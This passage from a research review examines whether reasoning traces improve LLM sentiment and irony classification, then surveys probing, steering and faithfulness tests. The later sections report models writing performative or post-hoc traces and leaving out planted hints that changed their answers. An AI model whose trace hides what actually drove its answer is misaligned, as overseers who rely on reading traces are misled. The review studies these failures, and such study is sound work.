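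Huang and Wang read the models' outputs to explain the pattern. On a clearly positive film review, a thinking model would often mention a small flaw, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally this changed the label. They argue that when there are 27 emotions to choose from, weighing details in this way helps the model tell disappointment from sadness. This is a believable account of overthinking, but they don't say how many labels changed. The film-review scores moved little, so either few labels changed or the reasoning corrected about as many as it made wrong.

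Earlier results on emotions were less encouraging. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, used chain-of-thought prompting with examples that included reasoning written by experts. The smallest model improved a great deal, but the larger ones hardly improved at all. When the researchers paired the examples with reasoning and labels drawn at random, the larger models' answers still resembled their usual answers more than the correct ones. These models seem to have already had fixed associations between texts and emotions, and their reasoning followed those associations without correcting them.

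The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Chochlakis and colleagues merged the 27 emotions into seven groups, allowed several labels per comment and tested only 100 comments. Their models, from 2023 and 2024, were not trained to write long traces, whereas the models with a thinking mode were. Either the finer labels or this training could explain the later gains.

Even with the later gains, the best score on the 27 emotions was 47.0%, with thinking on. So more often than not, someone who reads these traces will be reading a justification for a label that the annotators didn't choose.

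### Irony and sarcasm

The newest models in any of these sentiment studies are the ones that Guo and colleagues tested between December 2025 and February 2026. Besides the film sentences of SST-2, they used 784 tweets that annotators had marked as ironic or not, and 1,400 tweets that the writers themselves had marked as sarcastic or not. Irony and sarcasm are not sentiment labels, but they matter to sentiment because the words point one way and the attitude the other. These are the F1 scores (%) for direct classification and for a long trace, with no examples in the prompt:

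| Model | SST-2: direct | Long trace | Irony: direct | Long trace | Sarcasm: direct | Long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 56.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.8 | 95.4 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4 | 94.6 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 66.3 |

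On SST-2, a long trace changed every model's score by less than one point (about nine of the 872 sentences). On irony and sarcasm, it raised the scores of three of the five models, two of them by a lot. Guo and colleagues report these gains as relative percentages, so DeepSeek-V3.2's 10-point gain on sarcasm appears in their text as 19%. An ordinary step-by-step prompt was less reliable than a long trace, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's irony score by 5.0 points but lowering Gemini's by 4.6.

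Gemini may not have improved because it was already reasoning when asked only for a label. According to the study's efficiency figures, it used about 36 times as many tokens as Kimi-K2 to label SST-2 directly, and some of those tokens were probably hidden reasoning. GPT-5.2 used about 12 times as many as Kimi-K2, so its measured gains may also understate the effect of reasoning.

Reasoning had extreme effects on small models, in both directions. Qwen3-8B's sarcasm F1 rose from 32.0% to 67.7% with a tree search, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 62.1% to 52.2% with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-8B's gain reflects its low starting point as much as the reasoning. When it answered directly, it was right about only 32% of the tweets, and with two classes, reversing every label would have made it right about 68%. It must have been strongly biased towards one label, and a trace or a few examples could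 correct that bias without the model understanding sarcasm any better.

GPT-5.2 didn't have this problem, so its results better show what reasoning adds. With four examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning improved its score by 2.5 points on irony and 2.2 on sarcasm, but by only 0.2 on SST-2.

Guo and colleagues give examples of errors that a reasoning trace can fix. A model missed the irony in the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" when it answered directly, but caught it when it reasoned step by step. In an example from SST-2, a critic praises a film for being less cloying and preachy than others of its kind. The direct answer was negative, possibly because the model focused on "cloying" and "preachy", and the answer after reasoning was positive.

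### Opinions that the text only implies

Some texts express an attitude without using any opinion words. "The battery lasts two hours" only states a fact, but it is a complaint if it is about a laptop. Researchers call this implicit sentiment, and it was an early reason to think that classifying sentiment required reasoning.

In *Reasoning Implicit Sentiment with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2023) split the task into three prompts. The model first identifies the aspect of the product the text is about (e.g. battery life), then the opinion it implies (e.g. two hours is too short), and finally whether that opinion is positive or negative. They reported that GPT-3 with these prompts beat the previous best system by more than 50% in F1 without task-specific training. That figure is a comparison with an earlier system, not with GPT-3 answering directly, so we can't tell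 from it how much the three steps contributed.

Later researchers modified the three-step method. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the steps but drops the voting after each one, which used a lot of tokens. In one version of *Application of Multiple Chain-of-Thought in Contrastive Reasoning for Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2025), the model assumes that the text is positive and writes reasoning to support that, does the same for negative and neutral, and then compares the three. This may well improve accuracy, but it also shows that a model can write a trace for any label, since at least two of the three traces support a label that the model then rejects.

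Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, compared explicit and implied sentiment in laptop and restaurant reviews that mention several aspects. Four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, either gave the overall sentiment immediately or went through the aspects one by one first. Reasoning first mostly helped the smallest model, and mostly when the prompt had a single example. With one example, that model's score on implied sentiment in laptop reviews rose from 24% to 62%. Gains shrank as the number of examples increased. For the 27-billion-parameter model, an 18-point gain on restaurant reviews with explicit opinions had disappeared by the time the prompt had 18 examples.

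These accuracy figures measure how often each model agreed with a weighted vote of the models' own answers. Zheng and colleagues treated that vote as the correct label because the reviews came with labels for each aspect but none for the review as a whole. If reasoning had led one model to a better label than the rest, that label would have counted as an error.

The paper's most useful experiment needs no correct labels. It swapped neighbouring words in the reviews and tested whether the models still gave the same answers. The largest model mostly did when the opinions were explicit, with an average agreement of 0.80, but less so when they were implied, at 0.61. If a model gives a scrambled review the same label, it is probably relying on individual words, so step-by-step reasoning can't add much. Reasoning has more room to help when the sentiment is implied.

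### Two studies that report gains on ordinary reviews

Shen and Devaraj (2026), in *Cost-effective sentiment analysis with chain-of-thought*, report that reasoning improves accuracy on plain positive-or-negative reviews, contrary to findings that it doesn't help. The average gain was 2.5 points over four English and Chinese datasets. On SST-2, GPT-4 Turbo improved from 94.8% to 97.2%. They took the majority of five answers from each model, both with and without reasoning, so the voting can't explain the difference.

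The wording of the prompts might explain why the two results differ. Guo and colleagues only added "Let's think step by step", but Shen and Devaraj had the model list the words that carry sentiment, consider negation and contrast, and check for sarcasm before deciding. Those instructions include advice about sentiment, which could improve the label even if the model wrote nothing down. Shen and Devaraj's models were also already old in 2026, and their article is careless in places. It reports that raters gave the explanations an average score of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 3, but the percentages it gives for each score average about 2.6. For these reasons, their SST-2 result deserves less weight than the near-zero differences that Guo and colleagues found with newer models.

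Lima, Pinheiro and Caminha (2026), in *Portuguese Sentiment Analysis with Open-Source LLMs*, tested many more models (31) on 3,000 Portuguese reviews of products, films and apps, sorted into three classes by star rating. Without labelled examples, the step-by-step prompt did worse than the plain prompt for 21 of the 31 models. With examples, it did better for 21, but for 18 of those the gain was under one point, which is roughly the margin of error. The highest score, 81.7%, came from Llama 4 Scout with examples but no request for reasoning. The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning combined with labelled examples is the most robust choice, which is a stronger claim than these scores support.

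Sabiá-7B had one of the larger gains, from 49.0% to 76.9%. Lima and colleagues counted any reply without a readable label as an error, and they suggest that this model was bad at following instructions until it had more structure. So the model may have learned how to format its answer, much as R1 seems to have done with the film reviews.

It is also unclear how many models reasoned when prompted to. The shared part of the prompt includes instructions to return only the label and no other text "under any circumstances". The step-by-step part adds a request for an explanation, followed by another ban on additional text. Some models must have skipped the explanation, while others, such as GPT-5 and the distilled R1 models, would have reasoned under every prompt. Both behaviors would shrink the measured difference.

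### Which texts and labels gain

For ordinary reviews with two or three classes, there is no good evidence that reasoning first makes a current model's labels more accurate. Direct classification already gets about 95% of SST-2 right, which leaves little room for improvement. Results on five-class reviews are inconsistent. Reasoning improves accuracy on fine-grained emotions by 3 or 4 points on average in models trained to think, and it also helps some large models with irony and sarcasm. It probably helps with implied sentiment too, though that evidence comes from older or smaller models. Reasoning most clearly reduces accuracy on financial news, mostly because the models read too much into neutral sentences.

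The number of classes doesn't explain this list. Irony detection has only two classes, yet some models gained more from reasoning there than most models did when choosing among 27 emotions. The number of classes doesn't explain results outside sentiment either. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests sorting astronomical observations into five classes, three large models gained between 7 and 12 points from thinking. But *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), which used a very large set of diagnosis codes to label German descriptions of tumours, found that thinking often made Qwen3 models less accurate.

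Reasoning didn't improve accuracy on the financial sentences that annotators disagreed about, so ambiguity in this sense doesn't explain when reasoning helps either. A better guess is that it helps when the text contains a clue that a quick reading misses, like the trousers in the ironic tweet. When annotators have different opinions about a sentence, there may be no such clue. One could test this by labelling one set of comments with two, seven and 27 classes and running the same models with thinking on and off. None of these studies kept the texts the same while changing the labels.

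On easy reviews, a trace can also change only a small share of the labels. GPT-5.2 labeled 94.5% of SST-2 sentences correctly when it answered directly and 95.6% after a long trace. Even if it got no sentence wrong both times, the two sets of labels would differ on only about one sentence in ten.

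## Is the sentiment decided before the reasoning is written?

When a model gives an easy review the same label with or without a trace, it may have settled on that label before writing the trace. The trace would then justify a label already chosen, as an explanation written after the label does. Readers can't tell from the text alone, but researchers who have the model's weights can record its internal activations just before the trace begins and check whether they already predict the label.

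### Probes, ablation and steering

At every layer of the network, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called activations. A linear probe is a small formula that predicts some property of the text from that list. If $h$ is the list, the probe is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Researchers build a sentiment probe by running the model on labelled reviews, fitting $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for the positive ones, and testing the result on reviews they held back. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation of the positive reviews minus that of the negative ones. Both methods give a direction $w$ in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a review's activations lie.

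The usual score for a probe is AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high score means that the information is present, but the model may not use it. A car's odometer is a decent predictor of breakdowns, yet winding it back won't repair the engine. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes too. In ablation they remove the part of $h$ that lies along the direction (with $w$ scaled to length 1). In steering they push $h$ along the direction by some amount $\alpha$:

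$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (w \cdot h)\,w, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha w$$

Any large enough disturbance will spoil a model's answers, so a careful study does the same with random directions and compares.

### Is there a direction for sentiment?

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction representing sentiment in the activations of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. Five methods of fitting this direction to invented one-line film reviews, with adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible", gave similar results. The researchers then removed the direction while a model labelled real film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection behind SST-2. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. With two classes, for example, accuracy of 90% would fall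 to about 60%.

Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone. A comma has no sentiment, so the model was apparently using it to store a summary of the words before it. In most of the 27 negated phrases tested, such as "don't doubt", the negated word moved from the negative to the positive side of the direction between the first and tenth layers. A person explaining a label might write out that step ("the writer says not to doubt it, so this is praise"), but a small model from 2019 did something like it without writing any reasoning.

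Newer work suggests that a single direction captures only part of how models represent sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and had GPT-4o write a positive and a negative version of each in eight styles. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they subtracted the activations of each negative version from those of the matching positive one. Averaged over events, the differences pointed nearly the same way in every style, with cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975 (1 means the same direction). In a typical single pair, however, 83% to 91% of the length of the difference remained after they removed the shared direction. Some of the remainder varied with tone and intended audience, and some is probably just wording, since the two versions of an event can't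 use the same words.

A retrained probe can also easily find sentiment after a sentiment direction is removed. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.909 on SST-2, and 0.907 after the direction was removed and the probe retrained. This is consistent with the 76% figure, because the retrained probe could pick up sentiment anywhere in the activations, while Tigges and colleagues measured what the model itself could still do.

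Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, ran both kinds of test on two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes that used only eight emotion directions, such as joy and anger, labelled 88.7% and 90.7% of tweets correctly as positive or negative. But removing those directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random ones did. On SST-2, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and could have been chance. The comparison may understate how much the models rely on these directions, because the researchers scaled the emotion removal to match the random removal's effect on the activations, which in many cases probably left part of the emotion signal in place. Even so, a probe's high accuracy is very weak evidence of what the model uses.

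### Reading the answer before the trace

The sentiment studies above involve no traces, so evidence on timing has to come from other tasks. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five ordinary models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they applied their probe at the colon, before the model had written anything. The probe had to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. The accuracy changes here are averages over the five models, from the study's scores.

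| Task | Example | Probe AUC, worst to best model | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does an iPhone belong at the battle of Iwo Jima? | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

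The probe was almost perfect on anachronisms and social acceptability. It did worst on logic, and Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out those answers during the trace. They also suggest that probes generally do worse where reasoning helps more. The sports questions fit that pattern only loosely, since reasoning helped there about as much as on logic, but the probes still did well.

Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and did so more reliably than steering in random directions. Some traces then changed to support the answer the model was being steered towards. In one, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another trace, the model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest, which shows that a label need not follow from the reasoning before it.

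There are two reasons for caution. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general damage than a coherent rationalization. The researchers also intervened at every token after the prompt, including those in the answer. As they acknowledge, some flips may therefore have come from changing the final word directly rather than changing an earlier decision.

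Reasoning models are the more important case, because their developers train them to use the trace. Cox and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and found that the probe scored much lower on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed hardly any answers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine, or reply in words. A probe predicted that decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time, so the trace may still have changed a fair number of decisions.

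These are the shares of decisions that flipped under the strongest steering, in percent, with 100 examples in each direction:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool changed the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play songs. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100 in its trace. The model was easier to steer with thinking mode on than off, which is surprising because deliberation might be expected to catch the mistake. A steering direction from an unrelated true-or-false task did not flip any decisions.

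The failure to steer gpt-oss-20b may be due to the method used. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their own steering experiments because it routes each token through only some of its parts, and they thought it needed a different technique. But they also kept steering while the model wrote, so flipping its answer doesn't separate the effect of an earlier decision from the effect of steering during writing.

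### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, through the whole trace. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations so far. Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option immediately. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any. Using both the probe and forced answering helps because a probe can sometimes identify the eventual answer before the model itself would give it, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*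 (2026) points out.

On the easy exam, probes and forced answers were often correct from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. The researchers call this performative reasoning, meaning the model keeps writing as though the question were still open. On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance accuracy and improved at similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved over the trace. A difference near zero means the text kept pace with the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy exam and 0.012 on the hard one. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's traces lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

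When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, its trace went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. In contrast, when R1 was asked about a line of Python code, its trace favoured the Python 2 answer until step 38, where it identified the question as being about Python 3 and moved away from that answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

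In 215 of 522 traces on the easy exam, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. Reconsiderations (such as the "wait" that appears so often in R1's traces), sudden realizations and backtracking were less than half as common per step in those 215 traces as in the others. They are therefore some indication of uncertainty, but they didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction.

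An easy review seems closer to the recall exam than to graduate physics. If the pattern carries over, most traces for such reviews are performative. That is a guess from other tasks, and it assumes that judging tone is like recalling a fact.

### How long does the trace keep mattering?

Other experiments show that a trace can at least partly determine the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their traces on maths, logic and science problems. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which Gemma 4 often reached after only 13% to 23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

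To check that the text before the jump mattered, they altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump, and in 95% when they came after it. Much of the text after the jump still consisted of hedging and rechecking.

The researchers kept only traces where reasoning had clearly helped, and dropped every problem the model could already answer correctly without a trace. Their percentages therefore describe only problems that need one. When the model can label a review immediately, the label may be fixed before the reasoning starts.

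*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models solving grade-school maths problems could rarely give the answer after the first step, and that their accuracy rose gradually as the steps accumulated.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, removed the steps after it and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. They report that steps stop mattering 70% to 85% of the way through, but in their results the most influential step ranged from the fifth of eight on arithmetic to the last of 16 on a logic task. On that logic task, corrupting the reasoning made Gemma 2 more confident in the right answer, although it got 99% of the problems right. The same model relied heavily on its steps in arithmetic, so whether a trace matters can depend on the task as much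 as on the model.

Changing activations inside a trace can also shift the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, gave small distilled R1 models pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has five or six sides and the same question about a hexagon. They copied the activations of one word in the reasoning from one run into the other. This moved the model at most about halfway from one answer to the other. The swapped word was in the closing phrase, where the trace states its result, so the experiment shows that the model takes its answer from the trace's conclusion. It provides less evidence about whether the earlier steps contributed.

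*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides better evidence on that point. It moved activations from a reasoning run into a run that answered directly. On average, 17% of the transplanted states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Evidently, some states formed during reasoning contain what the model needs to solve the problem.

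### A decision, or just the tone of the review?

Each experiment studied either reasoning traces or sentiment, but not both. Someone could easily study both by putting a probe at the end of the prompt, just before a model reasons about a review. The probe would almost certainly predict the label well, but that result would be very hard to interpret.

A model represents the tone of a text even when no one asks for a label. The direction that Tigges and colleagues found also picked out positive and negative words in a French translation of *Harry Potter*, where there was no label to decide. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) derived a similar direction from emotion names and unlabelled sentences, and that direction separated positive from negative SST-2 sentences with an AUC of 0.772. A probe could therefore predict the label before the trace is written just by detecting that a review sounds unhappy.

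Logic puzzles have no tone that gives away the answer, but the social acceptability questions in Cox and colleagues' study might have one, since "keeping things clean" sounds nice. Cox and colleagues suspect that their probes detect general concepts such as plausibility, not anything like "my answer is A". That may be close enough for their purposes, because the concept usually determines the answer, but a review's tone can differ from its label.

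Suppose a model reasons about 1,000 reviews, and its final label matches the review's tone in 950 of them. A probe that detects only tone will predict 95% of the labels correctly, whether the model chose them before writing the trace or while writing it. We can distinguish these two cases only by using the 50 reviews where the label doesn't match the tone.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a similar confusion. A probe in the middle of a trace may pick up the option the model is about to name rather than the one it will finally choose, so they tested points where the two differed. On a synthetic reasoning task, probes on Qwen3.5-4B identified the next option named 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. On exam questions with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option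 named. They couldn't determine which of the many differences between the two experiments reversed the result, which was visible only because they had separated the two targets.

For sentiment, the equivalent is to test reviews whose tone and label differ, and to record the label both without a trace and after one. The SST-2 sentence about a less cloying and preachy film, which a model got right only after reasoning, is one example. These are the useful combinations for text that sounds negative:

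| Tone | Label without a trace | Label after a trace | What the probe's prediction can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Negative | Nothing, because tone and decision agree |
| Negative | Positive | Positive | Whether the probe detects more than tone |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Whether the final label was readable before the trace overturned the first impression |

The second row helps interpret the third. If the probe predicts "positive" in the second row, it can detect more than tone. If the same probe then predicts "negative" in the third, the model probably still favored "negative" when it began to write, and the trace changed the label. A probe that predicts "negative" in both rows probably detects only tone, so its failure in the third row would not be evidence about the trace.

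A comparison with a classifier that sees only the text would also help. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this comparison for models that choose whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the trace, a probe performed about the same as the text-only classifier, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.631. By the end, the probe's AUC had reached 0.976. Without the baseline, the earlier scores might have been mistaken for evidence of a weak early decision.

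Another check would be to run the model several times on each review. The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run. If ten traces for one review lead to six positive labels and four negative ones, a probe on those activations can predict at most six of the labels correctly, and the runs must have diverged after the prompt.

The hard part is finding enough texts whose labels change when the model writes a trace. On SST-2, they make up at most about one sentence in ten for GPT-5.2, and nobody outside OpenAI can probe that model. The ironic tweets that Guo and colleagues used look more promising. Judging by the gains in F1, a long trace changed at least fifty or so of the 784 labels for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Anyone with enough hardware can run these two models and record their activations.

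## How is a trace tested for faithfulness, and what do the tests find?

Most tests of faithfulness change the review, the trace or a short explanation, run the model again, and check whether the effect on the label is what we would expect if the explanation were faithful. Unlike probing, these tests don't require access to the model's weights. Researchers have run them mostly on exam questions and logic problems, but one study deleted reasoning steps on SST-2, and several checked short explanations of film-review labels.

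### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the model first answers as usual. The tester then adds a cue that points to a different answer and runs the model again. If the answer changes to match the cue, the cue presumably caused the change, and a faithful trace ought to mention it. The score is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{N_{\text{changed and acknowledged}}}{N_{\text{changed}}}$$

where $N_{\text{changed}}$ counts the answers that switched to the hinted one.

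Suppose a model labels the battery review negative, then changes the label to positive when the tester adds the line "Rating: 5 stars". The new trace contains an argument that the customer's delight with the screen outweighs a single fault, but no mention of the rating. The argument isn't absurd, but a reader couldn't tell from the trace that the rating had changed the label.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions from a broad exam and a graduate-level science set. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor or to the model itself in an earlier conversation. On average, each model switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's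 Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it only weakly.

Young also searched the traces and replies for words from the hint. About 87.5% of the traces contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces and none of the replies did. A user who sees only the reply would usually miss these words. R1's short explanation of the SanDisk label similarly left out the comparison with labelled examples.

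Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a study from Adobe, reports a much lower figure, with eleven models mentioning hints unprompted in 20.7% of trials. But this counts every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint, and a model that ignores a bad hint has little reason to mention it. When asked afterwards, the models said they had noticed the hint 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen it and left it out, but the hint was still in the conversation, so they could have answered by rereading it. When told in advance to report hints, the models reported every one, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of the control trials, which contained none.

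Nobody seems to have run a hint test on ordinary reviews. In an exam with four options, a model that changes its answer at random will land on the hinted option a third of the time. With only "positive" and "negative", every change lands on the hinted label, so ordinary variation between runs would look like an effect of the hint. The tester would have to run each review several times with and without the star rating as a hint.

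### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

Testers must also decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose the trace for the battery review reads, "The customer gave five stars, but I should go by the text. The screen is superb, so positive." A keyword search for "five stars" would pass this trace. A stricter judge would fail it, because the rating changed the label but the trace attributes the label to the text alone.

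Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from the *Lie to Me* experiment. A keyword search passed 74.4% of them. The same search followed by a panel of three model judges, which voted on the traces without a keyword, passed 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, passed 69.7%. The highest and lowest rates are 12.9 points apart, and the gap is much larger for some hints:

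| Hint | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the question give B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key says B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, the panel method passed 883 traces that Sonnet failed, while Sonnet passed only two that the panel method failed. The choice of classifier even changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the panel method and seventh with Sonnet. (The keyword figures also have a problem of their own. Young's rates for the separate hints average about 82%, not the 74.4% given for all of them together.)

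DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is 94.8% according to the panel method, 74.8% according to Sonnet, and 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. That study also used less explicit hints and possibly a different version of the model. Each figure therefore depends on the hint and the classifier as much as on R1, so none of them measures the faithfulness of R1 alone.

Sonnet's criterion is closer to what a reader wants to know. But Sonnet works only from the text, so it can classify whether the trace presents the hint as a reason, not whether the hint actually was one.

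### Traces that carry a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that a trace compresses a very large computation and must leave things out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first reproduced the usual gloomy result. Three ordinary models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered science and common-sense questions, and at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers failed to mention the hint. Then they measured how the hint had reached the answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $z$ and $z_h$ the traces that the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

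$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, z) - p(x, z), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, z_h) - p(x, z)$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is measured by leaving out the hint and using the trace the model wrote with the hint present.

For the battery review, the tester would remove the star rating but keep the trace about the delightful screen. If the probability of "positive" is 0.05 with the original trace and 0.60 with the trace about the screen, much of the rating's influence passes through that trace, even though it never mentions stars.

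With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three datasets, often about as large as the direct effect. When tags in the question gave the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests that the model took the answer from the tags and wrote a justification for it. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B showed an indirect effect from the professor hint on one of two datasets, and with the tags, its traces lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

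They also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. If $c$ of $n$ sampled traces mention it, the chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 traces. A model that mentions the hint in only one trace out of eight would reach about the same figure with 16 traces, but a user normally reads just one.

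The mediation result is much stronger. It shows that traces which fail the hint test can still affect the answer, so a failed hint test isn't evidence that the trace is mere decoration. (The model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was poor at it, with a precision of 36%, but this is less of a problem for the mediation result than for the 80% figure.)

The omission still matters, though, to someone who wants to know why a review got its label. The stars led the model to write about the delightful screen, and that trace led to the label, but the trace doesn't mention the stars. A reader would think that removing the praise for the screen would change the label, when removing the stars would have done it.

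### Arguing with the trace

A more direct test is to change the trace while keeping the review the same. The tester can cut the trace short, corrupt or delete a step, or insert an argument for the opposite sentiment. Scalena and colleagues, for example, checked the model's answer after each step to find when it stopped changing.

The RFEval benchmark, from Han and colleagues, inserts an argument. Call the model's normal output $o$ and its output after the insertion $o'$. The model passes on a question if

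$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1$$

Here $\chi$ is 1 if the output is consistent, meaning that the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all favor the same option, or the text gives a reason for changing sides. $\kappa$ is 1 if the inserted argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Han and colleagues use only questions where the inserted argument opposes the model's own view, because otherwise they would expect no change.

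For the battery review, the tester could start the model's trace with "The customer calls the screen superb, and a warranty will cover the battery, so this is positive." If the model continues this reasoning and answers "positive", it passes, even though the label is wrong. If it continues this reasoning but then answers "negative" without explanation, it fails for inconsistency. The model could also write that the review never mentions a warranty and still answer "negative". That is surely the best response, but it also fails under the current formula because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed.

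Twelve reasoning models failed on 49.7% of the questions, most often because they changed sides without explanation at some point after the inserted argument. Qwen3-32B had the highest pass rate, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the lowest, at 26.1%. The models passed 24% of coding questions and 28% of maths questions, but 70% of legal questions.

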